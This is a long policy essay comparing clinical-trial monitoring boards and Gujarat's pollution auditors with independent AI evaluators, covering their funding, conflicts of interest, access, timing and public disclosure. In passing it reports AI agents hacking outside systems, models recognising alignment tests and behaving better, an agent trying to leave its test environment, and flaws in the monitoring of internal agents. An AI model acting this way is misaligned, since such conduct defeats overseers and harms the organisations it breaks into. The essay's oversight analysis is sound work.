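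Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes with the drug than with a placebo. The chair's ties to Merck make it impossible to rule out that money influenced the VIGOR board, although none of this proves that it did, and a board with no ties might have voted the same way. A veto would not have helped, since the board did not want to stop the trial.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

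The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants, left 240 under the old rules and randomly assigned the other 233 to new ones:

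- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers revisited some of the plants, chosen at random, and repeated the auditor's readings. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The back-checks put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad firms with good ones.

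Emissions from the plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, a modest drop relative to the normal differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close, so an honest report had consequences. In AI, honest evaluations might change developers' behaviour much less if nobody had the power to act on them.

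The experiment tested the new rules together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have achieved far less. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. An engineer can check a chimney reading by repeating it, but two competent evaluators might reasonably disagree about whether the same model is deceptive. Still, the old system in Gujarat produced false reports about something that anyone with the right instrument could measure. A biased evaluator has more room to be lenient, and less chance of getting caught, when the answer depends on judgement.

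### Five ways of paying an AI evaluator

No AI evaluator works under anything like Gujarat's new rules. METR is the furthest from the old ones, at least in its funding. Its listed donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could easily survive a dispute with any one developer.

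Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the six-week assessment it is carrying out at the company, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. However, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* lets it accept funding from developers, including fees for evaluations, as long as it discloses the funding. By November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.

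According to the same policy, Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations with no conditions attached. These donations don't let the employers give Transluce orders, and Transluce deserves credit for publishing exact figures. But it would have to dismiss people if it lost more than a third of its income, and many of these donors probably own shares in the companies they work for.

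Apollo Research takes almost the opposite view. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on its findings, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

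There is a decent case for charging developers for evaluations. The developer creates the risk, so it should pay to have it examined, and evaluators that depend on donations can grow only as fast as donors allow. Fees are also easier to see than informal favours. However, Apollo's rules cover the fee for a single job, not the prospect of future work. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, warn that evaluators who need continuous demand from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable results to keep their customers happy. Gujarat's auditors had a similar incentive even without a fee that depended on the reading, because they knew who would be hiring the next year.

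Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic raises a broader problem because the two companies do other business together. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

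Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it is the largest user of Claude Code and earns money by helping other organisations adopt AI. A finding that Claude was unsafe could alarm Accenture's own clients. In an open letter published the same day, evaluators asked developers to avoid evaluators with which they do other significant business. In October, Anthropic defined independent evaluators as those that hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet the financial part of that definition but not the standard in the letter.

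Goodfire, a commercial company that studies what happens inside models, has links to two rival developers. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that OpenAI appointed it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but would not bar it from the work because of that stake.

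OpenAI reportedly also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Such work can be very useful, but giving Goodfire a say over release would be a mistake, because it would be judging a model it had helped fix, made by a company that might one day want to buy Goodfire.

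### Approving the evaluator's staff

A developer can influence an evaluation by vetting the evaluators as well as by paying them. Under the Transluce agreement, no one can work on OpenAI's premises without its approval, and OpenAI can screen people for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate grounds for refusal, because someone who sees unreleased models could leak them or sell what they know.

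But a developer could also cite "confidentiality" to reject a researcher who has criticised it in public, and an evaluator that expects a refusal may not propose that person. The developer should therefore have to give the evaluator written reasons for any refusal, and the evaluator's report should state how many people the developer turned down. An outside body could settle disputes. Drug companies have even more control over who sits on their committees, so AI evaluators would be asking for more independence than medicine provides. AI evaluators need more independence because they increasingly report to the public and few regulators look at the same evidence after them.

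Developers also control access, which even an evaluator that refuses their money still needs. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. METR has plenty of money, so future access probably tempts it more than payment does. Gujarat's factories, by contrast, had to accept an audit every year, even if they disliked the last one.

### Friends, former colleagues and effective altruism

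Some critics think the evaluators would be too close to the industry even if AI companies didn't pay them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing groups as too closely tied to the top companies. Other critics object to the groups' ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many of its supporters consider an AI catastrophe one of the most important dangers to prevent.

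Bak-Coleman combines the two complaints, arguing that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if BP and Shell had the same kinds of ties to their evaluators.

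METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR staff would often have to withdraw if they followed the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit someone they have lived with or dated. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's models, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

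METR answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to judge its models. They are right, and an evaluator whose staff all lacked industry experience would miss a lot. But these points explain why the ties exist without showing that they are harmless. Some diseases also have few experts, and those experts are still expected to declare their interests and sometimes to recuse themselves.

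The complaints also imply opposite mistakes. An evaluator who fears an AI catastrophe may be too quick to see danger, while one who has friends at the company, or hopes to work there, may be too slow. METR's published work doesn't clearly support either complaint. Its staff have exposed flaws in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but they have also agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk.

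The FDA's idea that strong views can be a conflict of interest is useful for AI evaluation too. A developer could fairly object to an evaluation team made up only of people who had campaigned to stop its work. Excluding everyone who worries about AI would be unreasonable, though, just as no cancer committee excludes doctors who worry about cancer. Teams with a mix of views would be more credible, and so would separate assessments by organisations with different backers, such as a donor-funded nonprofit and a government institute. If the two assessments agreed, neither organisation's ties could easily explain the result.

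METR judges individual conflicts of interest by asking whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a person's conflicts, and of what that person did in the assessment, would trust the work materially less. This is a good test, but its weakness is that METR applies it to itself. An outside ethics officer could apply it instead, at little cost.

### Pooled funds, random assignment and cooling-off periods

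Pooled funding is the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy, and the proposed contract that would let evaluators stop a release includes it. Each developer could pay into the pool in proportion to its spending on frontier models. This would cut the direct link between a harsh report and a lost fee. The pool could also cover computing costs, so evaluators would no longer rely on free credits.

Who runs the fund matters as much as who pays into it. If developers controlled its board, they could jointly favour lenient evaluators, because all of them would benefit. Government funding avoids this but brings political pressure. A reasonable compromise is a compulsory levy on developers, managed by people whom neither the developers nor the evaluators appoint.

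A pool also does little if the developer still chooses which evaluator to invite. Random assignment would remove that choice. It would also weaken the threat of losing future access, because a harsh evaluator would be as likely to get the next assignment as a lenient one. But random assignment is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had plenty of auditors who could do much the same job. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. SecureBio cannot replace Goodfire, for example, and random selection achieves little when only two evaluators are qualified.

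The draw could still work within each specialty as the field grows, after removing anyone with a conflict of interest. Embedded teams also need time to learn how a company works, so an assignment should probably last a year or two, not just cover a single model. Until there are enough evaluators for a draw, an independent administrator could choose the evaluator. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies accredit evaluators and broker between them and the companies, which would be a natural place to start.

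The AI field could adopt back-checks sooner. A second organisation could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests, or reread some of the records behind its conclusions. Automated tests are easy to repeat, while repeating three weeks of expert attacks on a monitoring system takes much more work. Even occasional repeats, though, would make a careless evaluator worry about being caught.

Cooling-off periods address the temptation for evaluators to go easy on a company that might later hire them. US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. AI evaluators need something similar, since one person helped assess Anthropic while discussing a job there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among the terms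 of its programme.

A long ban on evaluators joining the companies they assess might drive good people away from evaluation, because a year away from frontier research is a serious loss in this field and AI companies can pay much more than nonprofits. A sensible rule would make people who helped decide a report's conclusions about a company wait about a year before joining it, with some pay during that time. Junior staff would have a shorter wait. Anyone who started talking to the company about a job would have to leave the assessment that day.

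People who move the other way, from a developer to an evaluator, need a lighter rule. According to Bak-Coleman, a METR researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. It should have been disclosed to readers. But OpenAI ordinarily had no future reward to offer that person, and former employees know where the problems are likely to be. It should usually be enough for them to sell any shares, disclose the job and not evaluate their own past work. Some may even be biased against their old employer, as one might suspect of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

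### Would a veto make capture more likely?

Giving evaluators binding power would probably increase the pressure on them to report favorably, as defenders of a purely advisory role argue. But Gujarat's auditors could only write reports, not close plants, and under the old rules the plants still got the reports they wanted. The pressure came from the risk that the regulator would act on an honest report. Advisory evaluators will face the same pressure once customers, insurers or governments start to act on their findings, so keeping them advisory offers only limited protection.

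A captured evaluator would never use its veto, so the model would go on sale as if there were no veto. The harm would be indirect, coming from regulators and customers who took the evaluator's silence as approval.

The newer danger is capture by a competitor. A rival gains little by influencing an evaluator that can only give advice, but if the evaluator can block releases, delaying a competing model by a month could be worth a lot. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or its employees have tried to use their links to Goodfire or Transluce against OpenAI. But if either evaluator could block OpenAI's releases, OpenAI would have good reason to object to those links. AEF-1 forbids financial control by the developer under evaluation, but Bak-Coleman notes that it does not expressly forbid control by a competitor.

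When American heart associations write treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on recommendations relevant to those ties. A similar rule would suit AI evaluators. An evaluator with commercial ties could still test models and publish advice if it disclosed the ties, but only an evaluator without them could stop a release.

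Few current arrangements would qualify an evaluator to block a model's release. METR comes closest on funding, but Anthropic still chose to invite it. If a developer can pick its evaluator, the evaluator should be able to impose a short hold at most, even if the developer does not pay it.

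## Seeing results before the release decision

An evaluator with no ties to the developer can still give bad advice if it sees the evidence late or only in part. Committees that monitor clinical trials rarely have this problem. While a trial is running, the committee knows how patients on each treatment are doing and the sponsor does not, and medicine has worked hard to keep it that way.

### When sponsors have looked

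A sponsor that knows a trial's interim results can change the trial to suit those results. At a public meeting in 2001, an FDA official described an early trial of HA-1A, the sepsis antibody that later failed in the CHESS trial. The company's vice president for research sat in on the monitoring committee's closed session and saw an interim analysis of two-thirds of the data. The company then sent the FDA a new plan for analysing the results, with the drug judged after 14 days instead of 28. It told the agency that the people behind the plan had not seen any data, but the vice president had approved the plan.

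The published paper reported a p-value of 0.012 for deaths, which means a drug with no effect would produce a result at least that striking about 1% of the time. The FDA's own analysis, using the advance plan it considered best, gave a p-value of 0.6.

Seeing results early can cast doubt on a decision even when everyone means well. In a US government trial of a clot-dissolving drug for stroke, the steering committee wanted to enlarge the trial and change its main measure from patients' condition at 24 hours to disability at 90 days. Both changes were sensible, but the trial's statistician had seen the interim results and joined the discussions, and the FDA could not tell how far that knowledge had shaped the proposal. It told the institute running the trial to finish it as planned and start another with the new measure. Both trials succeeded, but the institute had lost the freedom to improve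 the first one.

Early results also affect the doctors who recruit patients. Thomas Fleming's course *Data Monitoring Committees* (2018) compares ten trials from each of two American cancer research networks. One network showed interim results only to its monitoring committees, and recruitment did not decline in any of its trials. The other let more people see them. Recruitment declined in five of its trials, two trials ended early when they should have continued, and two produced final results that were inconsistent with what the researchers had already published. The networks may have differed in other ways, and twenty trials is a small sample, but the differences all favored the network that restricted access.

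Richard Lilford and colleagues objected that the secrecy keeps patients ignorant and treats them as a means to an end. Fleming and colleagues replied that many patients join a trial partly to help produce a reliable answer, and that a spoiled trial wrongs them too. This reply justifies the secrecy better to future patients than to someone whose current treatment may be doing harm. That patient relies on the committee for protection, so the secrecy is acceptable only if the committee can see everything.

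### Five looks at the same data

A committee that checks the results often can mistake a chance difference for a real one, even if it has no stake in the result. Researchers usually compare two groups by calculating a z-score, the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a chance difference. By convention, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant, because chance alone produces one only 5% of the time.

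That 5% applies to a single look. If the committee looks five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the z-score passes 1.96, a drug that does nothing has about a 14% chance of seeming to have an effect. With five separate trials, the chance would be 23%. It is lower with five looks at one trial because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to be similar.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used correction in 1979. It requires a very strong result at the first look and lowers the threshold at each later one. For five equally spaced looks, the critical value at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

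| Look | Chance of a false positive so far, using 1.96 every time | O'Brien–Fleming critical value | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 13% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

With these limits, the chance of a false positive across all five looks is 5%. The early limits are strict because a few deaths can change the result, and because a false positive at the first look would end the trial before more data could correct it. The sponsor gives up little, since the final limit of 2.04 is only slightly stricter than 1.96.

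A colon-cancer trial from the 1980s shows the limits working. The researchers planned to check the results four times, once after every 125 deaths. In spring 1988 there were strong signs that a two-drug combination delayed the cancer's return, but patients' median follow-up was less than 18 months and the trial continued. By autumn 1989, after 301 deaths, the survival result had crossed the limit and the researchers released it. Follow-up until 1993 confirmed the early result, with an estimated seven-year survival of 56% with the drugs and 43% without them.

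### Orexigen and the LIGHT trial

Orexigen, a US drug company, ran the LIGHT trial to find out whether its obesity drug Contrave damaged the heart. It planned to continue the trial until 378 patients had had a heart attack or stroke or had died from cardiovascular disease. An early analysis, after about 90 of these events, would check that the drug did not double the risk, and the full trial was meant to rule out a much smaller increase.

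| Period | Events with Contrave | Events with placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2013 | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| November 2013 to March 2015 | 55 | 43 | about 1.29 |
| Whole trial | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

After the early analysis, the monitoring committee recommended releasing the data to the FDA under an agreed plan for access. On 3 March 2015, the committee reviewed newer data and recommended continuing the trial. Orexigen disclosed the first set of results in a patent filing the same day. A reader of the filing would have thought that Contrave cut the risk by about 40%, but the committee knew that patients taking it had recently done worse than those taking the placebo. The steering committee then recommended ending the trial, which stopped with 64% of the planned events and never answered its original question.

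The early result would have looked convincing to most readers. With groups of equal size and a drug that did nothing, a split as uneven as 35 to 59 would occur less than 2% of the time. But LIGHT's early analysis was designed to rule out harm. The result's z-score was about 2.5, while a trial designed to prove a benefit, with four analyses of its data, would have needed about 4.05 at that stage. The apparent benefit reversed in the next set of patients' results.

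Fleming also describes a comparison of two HIV drugs in which the early results changed sharply, as they did in LIGHT. By August 1991, 39 patients in one group and 19 in the other had become sicker or died. A year later, the count was 130 in each group.

### Who knows more

A committee's advice has much of its force because the sponsor has not seen the results. A sponsor that wants to reject the advice must either do so without seeing the evidence, which is hard to defend, or look at the results and risk the trial's credibility. Argos and Celsion both looked, and each found a subset of the data that it considered more favorable than the full results.

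An AI developer's staff trained the model, ran their own tests and have probably used it at work. If an evaluator objects to a release, the developer can always reply that the evaluator lacks context. Sometimes that will be true, but outsiders can't tell when, because the missing context is usually confidential.

An evaluator that knows less than the developer is more likely to be wrong about the model, which is a reason not to give it binding authority. But its advice is easier to dismiss than a monitoring committee's, so advice alone will achieve less in AI than in medicine. Defenders of a purely advisory role therefore cannot rely too heavily on the sixty-year record of advisory committees, which had an advantage over sponsors that AI evaluators lack.

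The best response is to let an evaluator hold a release when the developer has not provided enough evidence to judge the model's safety. An evaluator with limited access can make this objection reliably, even if it cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. The hold would be fair because the developer could end it by supplying the evidence. The two sides would need to agree on the required evidence before testing began, or a cautious evaluator could keep asking for more.

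A deadline would also help. The developer would have to send the evaluator any evidence it wanted to use against an objection by an agreed date. If it produced important evidence later, the release would wait while the evaluator read it. The developer could still win the argument, but it would gain nothing by holding back its best evidence.

Even an evaluator with the right figures can misread them without context. CAST tested drugs for irregular heartbeat that turned out to be killing people. The trial's monitoring committee saw the two groups only as X and Y. By its first meeting, there had been 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other, and it recommended continuing. By a later emergency meeting, the numbers were 33 and 9, and it recommended stopping immediately. Fleming uses the case to argue that committee members should always know which group is which. The CAST committee would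 probably have worried sooner if it had known.

A low rate of deception in an AI test can be just as ambiguous, because the model may be honest or may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

Better access would not end every disagreement. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Once both sides have read the same evidence, much of their remaining disagreement is about how much risk to accept, and the developer's inside knowledge gives it no special authority on that question.

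### Five chances to pass

Letting an AI developer see interim results is less risky than letting a drug sponsor see them, because the developer should act on them. If an early version of a model fails a safety test, the developer should fix the model and test it again. This becomes a problem when the fixes don't work and the developer keeps testing until it gets a pass.

Suppose an unsafe model passes a test 10% of the time, and the developer changes the model and retests it after each failure. If every version is still unsafe and the results are independent, the chance of a pass within five versions is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Within ten versions, it is about 65%.

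Independence is a strong assumption. If the versions are nearly identical and the test stays the same, a model that failed once will probably fail again, so the overall chance of a false pass could stay close to 10%. But staff may train the model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the test. Each version would then get better at passing without becoming safer, and the chance of a false pass could rise above 41%.

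A pass is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the developer can hide failed attempts. Suppose one model in five is unsafe before testing and safe models always pass. If a model passes on its only attempt, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 20% to about 2%. If the evaluator knows only that one of up to five versions passed, the chance is about 9%, though a published report would show the same result in both cases.

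An evaluator could correct for this much as O'Brien and Fleming did for clinical trials. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 10% across five independent attempts, each attempt would need a false-pass rate of about 2%. Raising the pass mark would make more safe models fail, so a longer test with new tasks for each attempt would be better, though more expensive. It would also help to withhold a pass until the developer had listed every version it tested, with the results, because an evaluator who sees only the final version can't compile that list.

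The FDA's advice to drug sponsors suggests another safeguard. At the 2001 meeting, the official said that a sponsor who really needed interim information for planning should put written questions to the committee, preferably ones with a yes or no answer. An AI evaluator could likewise tell a developer that a version had failed, and on what kind of danger, without handing over the tasks. The evaluator would then have a little of a monitoring committee's advantage, because it would hold results from a test the developer had never seen. But engineers find it harder to repair a fault they can't inspect, so the evaluator should hand over the tasks it no longer plans to use.

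### What METR can see at Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly. For its review of the company's Sabotage Risk Report, METR (2025) received the unredacted report and a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, got written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on similar material, including five passages missing from the public version of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

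METR saw much more than the public did, but most of it was documents Anthropic had already written and answers to questions METR thought to ask. An evaluator cannot ask about a failed experiment it doesn't know about.

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October should reduce that problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and can see about as much through its internal tools as its own risk assessors can. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions of sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in each one.

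Boero (2026) wrote in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. Anthropic cannot suppress their conclusions, but it has much more control over what evidence they publish, as the redactions in METR's November assessment showed. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

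For the release decision, though, access matters more than publication. An evaluator that can search the same records as Anthropic's risk staff can immediately check a claim of missing context, and could also find out how many versions failed a test before one passed. The new arrangement gives METR a much better basis for objecting, but no power to make Anthropic act on an objection.

Six people also cannot read everything. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said at a conference on the day of Anthropic's announcement that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, its numerical parameters. She added that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of its "harness", the software that turns it into an agent. A good harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so evaluators should see the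 whole product before a release.

Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators and their access. Until a government provides that support, METR's access will depend on an agreement with the company it is assessing.

### Days before a release

Evaluators need time as well as access. A January 2026 study found that the time they got before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days.

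Clinical trial monitoring committees work to a steadier timetable. For a typical trial lasting 18 months to four years, Fleming recommends about three weeks between locking the data and the committee's meeting. The statistician spends two weeks preparing the analysis, and the members, who already know the trial, have one week to read it. An AI evaluator may have to learn how a new model works, build tests, run them and write up the results in the same three weeks or less.

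Twenty business days is enough for some useful work. In three weeks, one METR employee found serious flaws in the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. A broad assessment would take longer. METR's review of the risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July came out sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. A developer would be unlikely to hold back a finished model for that long unless it already suspected something was wrong.

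A contract or law could give the evaluator a minimum of, say, 20 business days to test the model, starting when it has working access to the version meant for release. If the developer then changed the model substantially, part of the period would restart. Without a minimum, a veto could be worthless, because the developer could deliver the model the night before release and the evaluator would have to object without evidence or say nothing.

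### Before the release date

Evaluators would need less time just before a release if they started earlier. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to work with AI companies on regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI. In a pilot that followed in February 2026, METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Amodei, in a pledge quoted by Gyges, also wants embedded evaluators to help assess how companies train their models, and to report incidents.

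OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why a review at release is not enough. Its agents broke into other companies' systems, and although the first signs of the incident came in May, nobody understood them until July. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked outside systems during testing. He wants public, standardised testing tools built where developers work, as they work. The power to stop a release would not have prevented any of these break-ins, because they happened during testing.

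An embedded evaluator might have recognised the signs at OpenAI sooner, but the delay also suggests that access has limits. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any evaluator is likely to get, and they still took about two months to work out what the signs meant. Outsiders would help mainly by looking for different things, or by having no project of their own to finish.

Under continuous review, findings can go out of date because the model keeps changing. Committees that monitor clinical trials face a similar problem. In August 1989, the committee for a trial of the HIV drug zidovudine reviewed data that ended in May. The disease had progressed in 31 patients taking a placebo and only 8 taking the lower dose of the drug. An update two weeks later added 7 patients in the placebo group and 9 in the lower-dose group, so these new cases alone showed no advantage for the drug. The overall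 result still crossed the trial's limit for stopping, but by much less. An AI evaluator's findings can go out of date faster, since a developer might retrain a model within days of a test.

A review at release avoids this, because the evaluator tests the version that customers will actually use and has a definite question to answer. For the same reasons, release is the better point for a binding objection. During training, an evaluator will see many odd results that prove harmless or that the developer soon fixes, and a power to halt work over each one would cause constant disputes. At that stage, the evaluator should mostly advise and record which problems the developer fixed. At release, it could test the final version against that record and impose a hold if a serious problem remained.

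The exception is a model that is already dangerous inside the company. If an evaluator finds an agent trying to leave its test environment, neither the evaluator nor the board should have to wait for a release date to act. The agreement should let the evaluator call for the agent to be switched off the same day, and require a named executive to switch it off or explain to the board within hours why not.

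## Telling the public about a disagreement

An evaluator that finds a problem inside a company has to decide whom to tell. In a clinical trial, the monitoring committee tells the sponsor and almost nobody else. Its members promise to keep the interim results secret and normally keep their advice secret too, even if the sponsor rejects it.

A committee has reason to keep secret even the fact that it disagrees with the sponsor, because doctors and patients would learn a lot from an announcement that gave no figures. If a committee said publicly that it wanted a trial to stop and the trial went on, many doctors would assume the drug was dangerous or useless and stop enrolling patients. Investors would trade on the news. Silence would also become informative, because people who knew that a committee spoke up when it was worried would take a quiet year as a good sign.

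This secrecy harms patients less than it might seem to. It usually ends when the sponsor publishes the trial's results. Until then, a committee that thinks the sponsor is endangering patients can still go to a regulator or an ethics committee.

Confidentiality works badly when a sponsor discusses a trial's results while the trial is still running. The company can describe the results as it likes, while the monitoring committee members who could correct it have promised not to comment. Orexigen put the LIGHT trial's committee in that position with a patent filing in 2015. AstraZeneca did the same to the board monitoring its COVID-19 vaccine trial in 2021, but the public learned of that disagreement within a day.

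### AstraZeneca's 79%

The US trial of AstraZeneca's vaccine had about 32,000 participants. Two-thirds received the vaccine and the rest received a placebo. The US government helped pay for the trial, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a federal research agency, had set up the board that monitored it.

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic illness, so vaccinated people fell ill at about a fifth of the rate of the placebo group. The company based this figure on 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. The board had since seen newer data that suggested a lower figure, and it wrote to the company and the government that day. According to the *Washington Post*, which obtained the letter, the board thought the efficacy might be between 69% and 74%.

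NIAID published a statement soon after midnight saying the board was concerned that AstraZeneca might have used "outdated information" that gave an incomplete view of how well the vaccine worked. NIAID urged the company to review the data with the board and publish accurate figures quickly. AstraZeneca replied that it had set the February cut-off in advance, and promised newer results within 48 hours. It released them late on Wednesday.

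| Published | Symptomatic cases | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2021 | 141 | 79% |
| 24 March 2021 | 190 | 76% |
| Journal paper, September 2021 | 203 | 74% |

The correction was small. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure, 68% to 82%, easily includes 79%, and the vaccine plainly worked. But the cases missing from the first announcement were less favourable than the rest. Twice as many people received the vaccine as the placebo, so an efficacy of 79% implies that about 42 of the first 141 cases were in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group. All 190 cases split about 62 to 128. The 49 extra cases therefore split about 20 to 29, which on their own would suggest an efficacy of roughly 65%. Chance could easily explain the drop, but the board had good reason to object to a headline figure that left those cases out.

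AstraZeneca corrected its figure in three days, although nobody could order it to. It helped that the dispute was about a single number the company could recalculate. AstraZeneca also still hoped to sell the vaccine in the United States, and the FDA would eventually see all the data whatever the press release contained. It also helped that the public heard about the concern from NIAID, while the board kept quiet. NIAID would have been hard to dismiss as a critic looking for attention, because it was a federal agency that had helped fund the trial.

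Publicity also had a drawback. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, called the episode an "unforced error" by the company and thought the vaccine was probably very good. More than a dozen European countries had paused its use earlier that month because of rare blood clots. People already nervous about the vaccine may have remembered the accusation better than the correction, though a difference of three percentage points should hardly have affected anyone's choice.

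The AstraZeneca case is good evidence for letting a monitor correct what a company tells the public. It's much weaker evidence that publicity can stop a company from doing something it badly wants to do. AstraZeneca lost little by publishing a slightly lower number, while an AI developer that postponed a release might lose months of sales.

### How much secrecy AI needs

The main argument for secrecy in medical trials, that interim results change how people behave, hardly applies to AI. An AI developer already knows its test results, and a model's evaluation has no patients who might drop out after hearing bad news. A public objection might upset customers or investors, but it wouldn't make the evidence less reliable.

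A company may still have reasons to withhold details, such as protecting trade secrets, keeping useful information from attackers, or allowing time to repair a fault. These reasons seldom justify hiding the fact that an evaluator objected. The results of a clinical trial normally come out when it ends, but AI companies have no equivalent endpoint, so a confidential objection may stay confidential for good.

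In September 2026, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it. This is reasonable for a flaw like the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring, which anyone who read about it could have exploited. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days and then publish whether or not the company has finished the repair. Without a deadline, a company could avoid publication by never finishing.

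Ninety days is too long for a dispute about a release, since customers could be using the model for most of that time. A sensible compromise would let the evaluator announce immediately that it has a serious unresolved concern, and describe the flaw once the company has fixed it or the deadline has passed.

### METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's right to publish still varies from one job to the next. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The disclosure is useful, but readers cannot tell whether the approval process changed the post.

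METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in spring 2026 were blunt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February and soon afterwards wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, or harm caused by the model's own misaligned actions. In a review the following month, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak.

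METR's main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment tests. METR suspected that the model sometimes recognised them as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could have missed more. METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

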